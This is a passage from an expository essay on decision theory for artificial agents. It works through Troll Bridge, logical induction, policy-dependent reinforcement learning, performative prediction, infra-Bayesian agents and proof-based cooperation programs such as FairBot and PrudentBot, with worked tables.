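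An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10. Hardly anyone thinks Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so the bridge should be safe. The agent looks for proofs of what each action leads to and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If it can't prove anything about crossing, it wades.

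The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent crosses, and that it can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. It crosses only if it has also proved that crossing leads to 10 or to 0.
3. It has now proved two different payoffs for an action it takes, so Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.
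6. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10.

The agent can also prove that wading is worth 0, so it wades. The decision isn't unreasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that its own arithmetic is consistent. The problem is that it becomes certain the bridge would explode if it crossed, as if its choice could affect whether arithmetic is consistent.

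One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crossed must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The post's author compared the agent to a chess player. A player considering a move shouldn't assume that only a mad person would make it and that the rest of their moves would therefore be terrible, or they might reject a good move only because they had decided it was mad. This principle seems sound, and it applies to the bridge too.

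The post also describes an agent that weighs probabilities and does no better. This agent gives probability 0 to anything it can refute. If it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses, which is another form of the chicken rule. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected utility. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent gives this a probability of q, crossing should be worth 10(1 − q) − 10q, which is positive when q is below 0.5. But an argument like the one above makes the agent certain that crossing leads to an explosion, whatever q is. It would forgo the 10 from crossing safely even if an explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001.

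*Troll Bridge* compares its problem with the smoking lesion. In both, an internal fault (the lesion, or an inconsistency in the agent's logic) makes an action more likely and also causes harm, so the agent avoids the action. Proof-based UDT, much like EDT, treats an action as new information and infers what else would then be true. It uses proofs instead of conditional probabilities, but like EDT it still tends to treat what an action indicates as something the action causes.

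### Probabilities for logical facts

A reasoner with limited time can know a program's code without yet knowing its output. It could give each possible output a probability and calculate the expected utility conditional on each one. Soares and Fallenstein warned that this may reintroduce EDT's problem with actions of probability zero. They also thought that no satisfactory theory of such probabilities existed at the time.

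Logical induction, a later method, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by treating the probabilities as prices in a market. Simulated traders bet on the statements, and the method sets prices so that no trader in a large class can keep making money without risking much. The prices may be inaccurate at first, but they improve. An agent can use them to estimate the payoff of each action, conditional on taking it.

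These estimates can be badly wrong for actions the agent never takes. Forced exploration can correct them by making the agent take a random action with some small probability. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. If it plays similar games often enough, it can learn that the ten-dollar bill is worth ten dollars.

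But exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who would never steal. The interviewer may not predict a random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so stealing looks profitable when the agent explores. But if the agent's policy were to steal, it wouldn't get the job.

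Exploration doesn't solve Troll Bridge either if the troll also punishes random crossings. The post states, without proof, that a logical-induction agent facing the bridge repeatedly may cross for a long time, getting 10 each time, but eventually finds the argument from Löb's theorem and stops. An agent that learns only by trial and error can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough, because it never considers that argument.

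In a 2021 post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski nevertheless argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones. He claims he can "Dutch-book" any agent for which the two differ, meaning he can offer it bets that it will accept but that together guarantee it a loss. He doesn't work out the bets in the post, but he explains why he thinks CDT's counterfactuals prevent an agent from learning.

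Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a perfect predictor, with $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the large one. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box.

| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| CDT's counterfactuals | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| Logical counterfactuals | 10 | 1 |

If the agent tries taking one box, it gets $10, as the logical counterfactuals predicted. But once the agent knows that it took one box, p is 1, so CDT's counterfactuals also give $10 for that choice. They give $11 for taking both, which the agent can't check because it took only one. If it takes both next time, it gets $1, and CDT's counterfactuals imply that taking one box would have paid nothing. The agent can apparently go on like this forever without learning to take one box. Demski regards this as a failure of learning, while a causal decision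 theorist would say that the agent was right about the $11. The example shows the drawback of CDT's counterfactuals but doesn't refute them, because the agent never observes the payoffs in dispute.

Demski accepts that Troll Bridge is a real problem for his position, since an agent that calculates counterfactuals from conditional probabilities refuses to cross. He proposes keeping the two equal in real situations without calculating one from the other. Suppose the agent's counterfactual value for crossing is 10. In the argument against crossing, we suppose that the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10, so its conditional expectation falls to −10. But its counterfactual value can stay at 10, so the agent may be crossing for a good reason, and we can no longer conclude that it crosses because of a fault in its logic. The argument therefore fails, the agent never proves that crossing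 is bad, and its conditional expectation also stays at 10.

Demski had not constructed a theory that does this. Such a theory would need rules strict enough to make counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as the agent learns, but loose enough that a proof about an action doesn't automatically fix its counterfactual value. One candidate is a bet that is refunded if the agent doesn't take the action, and whose price doesn't have to reflect certain proofs. Demski admits that this departs radically from the usual definition of conditional probability. He also leaves evidential blackmail and counterfactual mugging to a separate theory of updatelessness, so even a successful version would cover only part of what UDT was meant to do.

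*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning in groups of agents, assumes that the agents have already agreed on a method for evaluating counterfactuals. Classical game theory assumes that if one agent changes its policy, the others keep theirs. The paper drops this assumption and lets the agreed method include functional relations between agents. It defines an "embedded equilibrium" as one in which each agent's behaviour is the best response according to that method. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used here, switching from mutual cooperation to defection changes an agent's payoff from 2 to 3 if the other agent's choice is held fixed, but from 2 to 1 if the method links their choices. The definition gives precise answers once everyone has agreed on the links, but somebody has to specify them, as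 with the graph.

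## Environments that react to a prediction of the agent's policy

An agent that supposes its program gives a different output has to work out what else would be different. Whoever describes the environment can settle this in advance by specifying how the environment responds to each policy the agent might have, so the agent no longer has to reason from an impossible supposition. Even then, there are two ways to evaluate a choice, and they give different answers in Newcomb's problem.

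### Rewards that depend on the policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Researchers usually model its environment as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s. The environment then gives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, add the agent's policy π as a third input. In these policy-dependent environments, the rewards R(s, a, π) and the transitions T(s, a, π) can change with the policy even when the state and the action stay the same.

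Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that, as an experiment, chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style of driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and the careful days go better because there are fewer accidents. The manufacturer then sells a car that always drives carefully. Once other drivers learn this, they start cutting it off, so its journeys take longer and careful driving loses some of its safety advantage. Bell and colleagues cite reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars like this. The experiment correctly measured the value of a careful day under the mixed policy, but that value is lower when the car is always careful.

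The value of an action therefore depends on the policy. Bell and colleagues write q_π(a | s) for the expected total reward from taking action a in state s while following policy π, with later rewards counting for less. The environment determines this value even for actions with probability zero under π, so calculating it avoids EDT's problem of dividing by zero.

Rewards can depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that simulates the agent at every step to check whether it would have taken the same action if all its past rewards had been zero. The agent gets 1 if so and −1 if not. An agent that guesses this rule from its rewards and starts ignoring them on purpose could still be penalised, because if its rewards had all been zero, it would have had no reason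 to guess the rule and might have acted differently.

### Newcomb's problem with an unreliable predictor

Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor has accuracy α. We can imagine that the predictor runs the agent's program once, with fresh random numbers, and misreads the result with probability 1 − α. It fills the opaque box if it correctly reads "one box" or misreads "both boxes", so the chance of a full box is

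pα + (1 − p)(1 − α) = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The agent also gets the extra $1,000 whenever it takes both boxes. In dollars, its policy is worth

V(p) = 1,000,000 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + 1,000(1 − p).

With α = 0.9, the values are as follows.

| Probability of taking one box | Chance of a full box | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $101,000 |
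| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 1 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,000 |

In every row, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, because the row fixes the agent's policy and therefore the chance of a full box. But the policy's value rises down the table. Moving from p = 0 to p = 1 changes it by 1,000,000(2α − 1) − 1,000 dollars, which is positive when the predictor's accuracy α is above 50.05%.

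In an ordinary Markov decision process, an optimal policy always selects an action with the highest value under that same policy. Bellman's optimality equation expresses this fact, and programmers rely on it when they build agents that improve a policy one action at a time. The bottom row of the table shows that this can fail when the environment depends on the policy. The best policy there always takes one box, although taking both has a higher value under that policy.

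The counterexample needs a predictor that forecasts the agent's policy rather than its act. If the predictor could foresee the outcome of the agent's random choice, agents that took one box would find it full 90% of the time regardless of p. The reward would then depend on the action alone, and an ordinary Markov decision process could represent the problem. Bell and colleagues think that forecasting the policy is more realistic for artificial agents, since a program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can predict the probabilities. This seems right as long as the predictor doesn't know the starting value from which the pseudo-random generator computes its numbers. A predictor with both that value and the code could work out the act itself.

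### Choices that still look best once made

A policy is ratifiable if every action it might select has the highest value, given that the agent follows that policy. In symbols, if π(a | s) is above zero, then no action b has q_π(b | s) greater than q_π(a | s). In Newcomb's problem, only always taking both boxes is ratifiable, because a policy that sometimes takes one box gives up $1,000 each time it takes only one.

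An agent that tests its policy in this way holds the forecast fixed while it compares actions, as CDT does, whereas an agent that maximises V(p) lets the forecast vary with the policy, as policy selection does. The two agents differ over the same $1,000 that causal decision theorists and their opponents disagreed about.

Sometimes no definite choice is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues take the standard example, Death in Damascus, from a 1976 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted where the traveller will be tomorrow and will go to that city. Suppose surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0, and the traveller stays with probability d. Death knows d and waits in Damascus with the same probability, so staying is worth 10(1 − d) and fleeing is worth 10d. If the traveller is certain to stay, fleeing is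 worth 10 and staying is worth 0, and these values are reversed if the traveller is certain to flee. Only d = 0.5 is ratifiable, because both cities are then worth 5. It is also the best policy, because the traveller's expected utility is 20d(1 − d), which peaks there.

Even then, CDT needs an extra rule to reach this answer. *Death in Damascus*, a page on the Alignment Forum, explains that a traveller who is about to flee realises that Aleppo is fatal and decides to stay, then realises that Damascus is fatal, and so on. The usual reply is to let the traveller randomise. But once the traveller expects to toss a fair coin, both cities look equally good, and so does any other way of choosing between them. The extra rule must therefore select the policy that is consistent with itself.

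Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death can read d exactly and always goes to whichever city the traveller is more likely to choose, or to Damascus if they are equally likely. Whatever d is, one city is certain to be safe, so a ratifiable policy would have to choose that city every time, but then Death would be there. Bell and colleagues believe that many realistic environments are continuous. For example, even a predictor with the agent's source code may have to estimate the agent's action probabilities by running the code many times.

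A ratifiable policy can also be a poor one. In another of their examples, an agent and an opponent with the same policy each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A is ratifiable, but so are always choosing B and choosing A with probability 1/3, which has an expected payoff of only 2/3. The best policy, meanwhile, can be far from ratifiable. Suppose A pays 1 and B pays 0, but the environment subtracts 100(x − 0.5)² from either payment, where x is the agent's probability of choosing A. The best policy then chooses A only 50.5% of the time, even though A always pays 1 more than B.

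Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable. The requirement is hard to defend when programmers are deciding which policy to install. They would be accepting $101,000 instead of $900,000 because of a comparison that holds the forecast fixed, even though they know the forecast will change with the policy.

### Policies that learning agents converge to

The results of Bell and colleagues show that a learning agent can't be expected to find the better policy by experience when the rewards depend on its policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) did report a case in which unmodified learning agents, given a version of Newcomb's problem, learned the action with the highest expected utility.

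Bell and colleagues study value-based agents, which keep an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After taking an action, the agent moves its estimate towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of what comes next. It mostly takes the actions with the highest estimates and occasionally tries others. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's policy settles, it settles on a ratifiable policy, at least in the states that the agent keeps visiting. The proof assumes that the estimates become accurate for that policy, and that the agent eventually takes actions with lower estimates only to explore, and does so ever more rarely. If another action were worth more under that policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the agent would switch.

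Suppose such an agent plays the 90% version of Newcomb's problem many times and starts out nearly always taking one box. It earns about $900,000 a round. When it explores by taking both boxes, it gets about $901,000 on average, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often. The agent's estimates for the two choices fall, but the estimate for taking both boxes stays $1,000 higher, and the agent ends up earning about $101,000 a round. Its estimates were accurate for the policy it had at each stage.

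Exploring less can lead the agent to the best policy. If it stops trying some actions, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the actions it keeps taking must all be worth the same. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always taking one box. An agent that had a few bad experiences with two boxes early on, when the predictor expected it to take both, might never try them again, and it would then have the best policy only because it had stopped checking the alternative.

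An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it picks another. It can't converge in Death in Damascus, because the only ratifiable policy is an even mix and an ε-greedy agent never mixes evenly. It may still visit the two cities equally often in the long run, but it dies almost every time, because Death reads each day's policy and that policy is nearly certain to choose one particular city.

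A softmax agent's action probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates, so actions with similar estimates get similar probabilities. A "temperature", which falls as the agent learns, sets how large a difference in estimates must be to change the probabilities much. Bell and colleagues tested this agent on a version of Death in Damascus in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. Fleeing with probability 2/3 is both the only ratifiable policy here and the best one. In at least 20,000 runs at each of many cooling speeds, the agent reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

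But slow cooling doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which only an even mix is ratifiable, but an agent that comes close to it learns to move away. They prove that a softmax agent that keeps exploring almost surely never settles there. They also tried rock-paper-scissors with a win worth 1, a draw worth 0 and a loss worth −10, against an opponent that plays each move with the same probability as the agent. In five runs each with softmax and ε-greedy agents, the policies kept swinging between moves, and the ε-greedy agents' swings kept getting longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that neither type ever settles in this game, but couldn't prove it.

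The agent would have done worse if it had settled on the game's only ratifiable policy, which is to play each move a third of the time. That policy is worth (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3, the lowest value of any policy. An agent that always played rock would draw every game and get 0. Always playing rock isn't ratifiable because paper would beat an opponent that always plays rock, although an agent that switched to always playing paper would draw again.

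A learner can avoid this problem by estimating the values of whole policies instead of single actions. Earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite shows that such learners converge to the best of the policies they consider. This approach is hard in practice because there are far more policies than actions. Bell and colleagues also expect most real environments to react only partly to the policy, and would rather extend the well-developed value-based methods to detect and correct these failures.

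### Forecasts that change what they predict

The same gap appears when the agent is the forecaster. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of such cases, gives the example of a navigation service that predicts the fastest route home from a concert. If enough drivers follow its advice, that route becomes congested and is no longer the fastest, even though nobody has tried to deceive or exploit the service.

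Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general theory of forecasts that affect their own accuracy. Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a piece of data z. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss on the data it gives rise to, so that θ minimises

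PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model θ\* is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that θ\* produces. Testing stability means comparing models on that fixed data, whereas finding the optimal model means evaluating each model on the data it would itself produce. Stable models therefore correspond to ratifiable policies, and optimal models to the policies with the highest value.

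Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with coins whose bias depends on the forecast. Half the coins favour heads and half favour tails to the same degree, so a single number θ describes the forecasts for both. For coins that favour heads, the model forecasts a 0.5 + θ chance of heads, and the true chance is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where ε measures how strongly the coin reacts to the forecast. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The two models compare as follows when μ and ε are both 0.2.

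| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reaction | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The stable model is exactly right about the coins, but the optimal model has a lower loss. The optimal model exaggerates because a more extreme forecast makes the coins more biased and so easier to predict. Someone who wanted accurate forecasts would prefer the stable model. A definition of the best available action would still select the exaggerated forecast if it were given preferences based only on the loss, but the mistake would be in those preferences.

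Companies usually deal with shifting data by retraining their models on the latest data. In the coin example, retraining moves θ from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and on towards the stable value of 0.25. If the company starts with the optimal model, retraining moves θ away from the optimum, from 0.333 to 0.267 and then to 0.253. The learning agent drifted away from taking one box in much the same way.

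Retraining needn't converge. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 0.5, and 1 if it is lower. No forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0. The optimal forecast is 0.5, which is always wrong by a half. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining does converge if the data react weakly enough to the model and the loss is smooth and curves sharply enough around its minimum. Under similar conditions, they show that the distance between the stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is how quickly the loss can change with the data, ε is how strongly the data react to the model and γ is how sharply the loss curves.

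This is reassuring for a bank whose customers adjust their finances slightly to suit its credit model, but it doesn't carry over to Newcomb's problem. For a fixed forecast, the agent's expected payoff is linear in p, so γ is zero and the theorem sets no limit on the distance between the ratifiable policy and the best policy. The ratifiable policy is p = 0 and the best policy is p = 1, which are as far apart as possible.

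A stable model is also much easier to recognise than an optimal one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that we can check whether a model is stable by using it and seeing whether retraining changes it. To confirm that a model is optimal, we have to know how every other model would do on the data it would produce. An engineer who knows this can choose the optimal model even by CDT's standard, because the choice of model causes the reaction. Perdomo and colleagues accordingly describe D(θ) as the result of an intervention on the model's settings.

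### Preparing for the worst case

All these calculations assume that somebody knows how the environment reacts. An agent that has to find out could start with a probability for every possible environment, as AIXI does, but a complete hypothesis about a world with a predictor would have to include the predictor's model of the agent. Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a research programme in AI safety, describes the resulting loop, in which Alice simulates Bob while he simulates her and the simulation never ends. An agent with limited computing power also can't work with hypotheses more complicated than itself, so the true environment probably isn't among the ones it considers.

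Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy developed with a collaborator who writes as Diffractor, allows hypotheses to be incomplete. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of the set. The agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change at every step, and an opponent may be choosing them. The agent plays the second machine, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. It keeps doing so even if the first machine pays more often for a long time,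 since the opponent might be luring it into switching.

The theory represents a predictor with a hypothesis that has one member for each policy the predictor might forecast. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a post in the series that introduced the theory, adds a fictional outcome called Nirvana, which has infinite utility and occurs whenever the agent departs from the forecast. The following table shows the result for a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem.

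| | Forecast is one box | Forecast is both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | Nirvana |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 |

The worst case for taking one box is $1,000,000 and the worst case for taking both is $1,000, so the agent takes one box. It never expects to reach Nirvana. The infinite utility ensures that a wrong forecast is never the worst case. The post also considers giving Nirvana a finite utility, which makes the mathematics neater but can make the trick fail for predictors that forecast what the agent would do in very unlikely situations or in the distant future.

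In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes, like Newcomb's problem". A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an explanation of the theory on LessWrong, objected that the agent looked like an EDT agent that gives wrong forecasts a probability of zero, with Nirvana obscuring this.

EDT and infra-Bayesianism agree on this version of Newcomb's problem, but they differ once the agent learns something before it acts. An EDT agent discards the possibilities that its observation rules out, while an infra-Bayesian agent records what they would have been worth and adds that to the value of whatever it does next. In counterfactual mugging, suppose the coin has landed tails. If the forecast is that the agent pays, the recorded value from heads is 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000, and paying adds 0.5 × (−100) = −50, for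 a total of 4,950. If the forecast is that the agent refuses, the recorded value is 0 and refusing adds nothing. Nirvana rules out the cases where the action doesn't match the forecast, so the infra-Bayesian agent pays, whereas an EDT agent refuses. Policy selection gave the same figure of 4,950 before the toss, and both calculations depend on the same prior probability of heads.

### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

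Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes. The agent needs to store only the corners of a set of distributions, even if the set is infinite, because the worst case always occurs at one of them. At each step, it calculates the worst-case value of each candidate policy, including randomised ones, and draws an action from the policy with the highest value. The environment receives both the action and the policy, so it can respond to either.

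For Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues always put $1 in the transparent box, and put $10 in the opaque one only if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. If the predictor's accuracy is α, taking one box earns an average of 10α dollars and taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so the break-even accuracy is 55%. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took both boxes when the accuracy was below 55% and one box when it was above, earning the best possible average reward. They report that the same method also finds the best policy in both versions of Death in Damascus.

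However, the researchers had given the agent the complete table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Because the agent knew the accuracy, each policy gave a single probability that the box was full, and with only one distribution to consider, the worst-case expected reward is the same as the ordinary expected reward. Any program that calculated V(p) for each policy and picked the highest would have done equally well. The experiment confirms that the software selects policies correctly, but it doesn't test whether worst-case reasoning helps against a predictor. Bell and colleagues' agents faced a harder task because they had to learn from rewards alone.

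Worst-case reasoning did matter in another experiment, though that experiment involved no prediction of the agent's policy. One of two slot machines paid more often than the other, but in risky worlds it also had some chance of costing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start.

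| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the agent from a disastrously wrong prior, but it lowered its payoff by about 39 in worlds that were nearly all safe. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did at least as well in both settings.

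Caution can cost far more in a policy-dependent environment. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, and knows only that the predictor's accuracy is between 50% and 90%. Always taking one box is worth at least $500,000 (at 50% accuracy), and always taking both is worth at least $101,000 (at 90%). If the agent tosses a fair coin, the chance of a full box is 0.5 whatever the accuracy, so the policy is worth exactly $500,500. No other policy has a worst case this good, so the agent tosses the coin. If the accuracy is 90%, the agent gives up $399,500 compared with always taking one box, to guard against losing $500 if the accuracy is 50%. A Bayesian agent that considered every accuracy in the range equally likely would take one box.

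## Agents that predict each other

Each problem so far has specified how the predictor responds to its forecast. But a predictor may also be an agent with its own preferences, which chooses what to do by forecasting how the first agent will respond.

### When better prediction is a disadvantage

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game that Vladimir Slepnev devised for a human and an artificial agent that can simulate the human completely. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human doesn't know in detail how the agent works, but has heard that it is a very good predictor. He writes 9, reasoning that the agent will foresee this and write 1. The agent, which uses updateless decision theory (UDT), writes 1.

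Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that an agent can lose money by being the better predictor. Once the human has settled on 9, the agent can get at most $1, so its final step isn't a mistake. The agent does badly because the human expects it to give way. If he thought the agent couldn't predict him, writing 9 would be risky, and he might write 5 instead.

The agent could instead have a policy of always writing 5. If a fraction r of human players would foresee this and write 5, while the rest would write 9 anyway, the policy earns 5r dollars on average. An agent that gives way earns $1 if everyone writes 9 against it, so always writing 5 is better when r is above 20%. As with refusing blackmail, this policy helps only if the other side foresees it. Slepnev's human relies on the agent's reputation, not its code, so a definition that ranks policies has to specify whether changing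 the policy would change that reputation.

A similar difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem if the agent can work out what its predictor did. Once the agent knows what is in the opaque box, it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty. A commenter on *Agents That Can Predict Their Newcomb Predictor*, an Alignment Forum post, accepts that taking both boxes may be right if the agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, but is worried that the agent can prove that taking one box pays nothing and can't prove that it pays $1 million.

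### Best replies that are missing or not unique

Requiring both players in Slepnev's game to reply optimally to each other doesn't determine what they write. The best reply to any number n below 10 is 10 − n, and if one player writes 10, the other gets nothing whatever they write. All eleven pairs that add up to 10 are therefore Nash equilibria, which means that neither player can gain by changing only their own number. Both players writing 10 is also an equilibrium, although both get nothing.

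Other games have no stable pair of definite choices. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. The only equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly, as the traveller did in Death in Damascus.

If two programs each run the other's code to find out what it will do, as Alice and Bob did, neither ever returns an answer, so neither gets as far as comparing replies.

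### Programs that search for proofs about each other

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. The programs avoid the regress of simulating each other by using proofs instead.

An older solution is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate, and neither programmer could do better by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this kind of stable pair a program equilibrium. However, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one program's code makes the other defect.

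Barasz and colleagues' first program, FairBot, searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

When FairBot plays another FairBot, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. But the two programs always cooperate, for the following reason:

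1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.
2. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, A and B are both true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable, so both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

In the five-and-ten problem, the same theorem led an agent to take the smaller bill. Here it benefits both players, because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation, so the proof helps make its own conclusion true. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms. Unlimited proof search isn't computable, but Barasz and colleagues note that a version of FairBot that checks every proof up to a large enough length also cooperates with itself.

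*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents a pair of FairBots as an equilibrium between programs. A program playing against FairBot can't get the payoff of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, because FairBot doesn't cooperate with defectors. No program can get more than 2 against FairBot, and another FairBot already gets 2.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot also assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot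 cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't rule out such a proof without assuming its own consistency.

The following table gives the payoff to the program in each row, with the same payoffs as before.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

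Defecting against CooperateBot may seem unfair if we think of it as a trusting person, which Barasz and colleagues warn against. They compare it to a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't, and people feel no obligation to repay the virus by infecting their friends.

### Whether any program is best

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three programs against every opponent in the table. But no program can do best against all possible opponents, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

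Barasz and colleagues hoped to avoid this by considering only "modal agents", whose choices depend on what they can prove about their opponent's behaviour rather than how its code is written. But this class includes TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1. More generally, for any two modal agents that behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues also report that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with some sufficiently slow variant of FairBot.

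"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" suggests that agents like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, and that PrudentBot is good enough against the modal agents one might actually meet. This is plausible, but the paper leaves open how to formalize it. A formal version would need some way to weight possible opponents, and PrudentBot's advantage would depend on those weights.

In games with several good outcomes, programs also need a way to choose among them. Barasz and colleagues say that adapting FairBot and PrudentBot to other games would turn those games into coordination or bargaining problems, but would not solve them. In Slepnev's game, for example, one program might look for a proof that its opponent will accept an equal split, while the other looks for a proof that its opponent will accept $1.

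The result is most useful to programmers who know that their opponents will read the code. In that case, even causal decision theory (CDT) allows a programmer to submit PrudentBot, because the submitted code causes the opponent's response. Barasz and colleagues don't claim that intelligent agents in general will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because their setup requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly very long computations.

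### A grain of truth

Agents that can't read each other's code can still learn about each other by playing repeatedly. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each policy the other might have and updates these probabilities as it observes the other's actions. Its prior has a "grain of truth" if, for some constant C above zero, it gives every possible history at least C times that history's true probability. Any prior that gives the other agent's actual policy a positive probability meets this condition.

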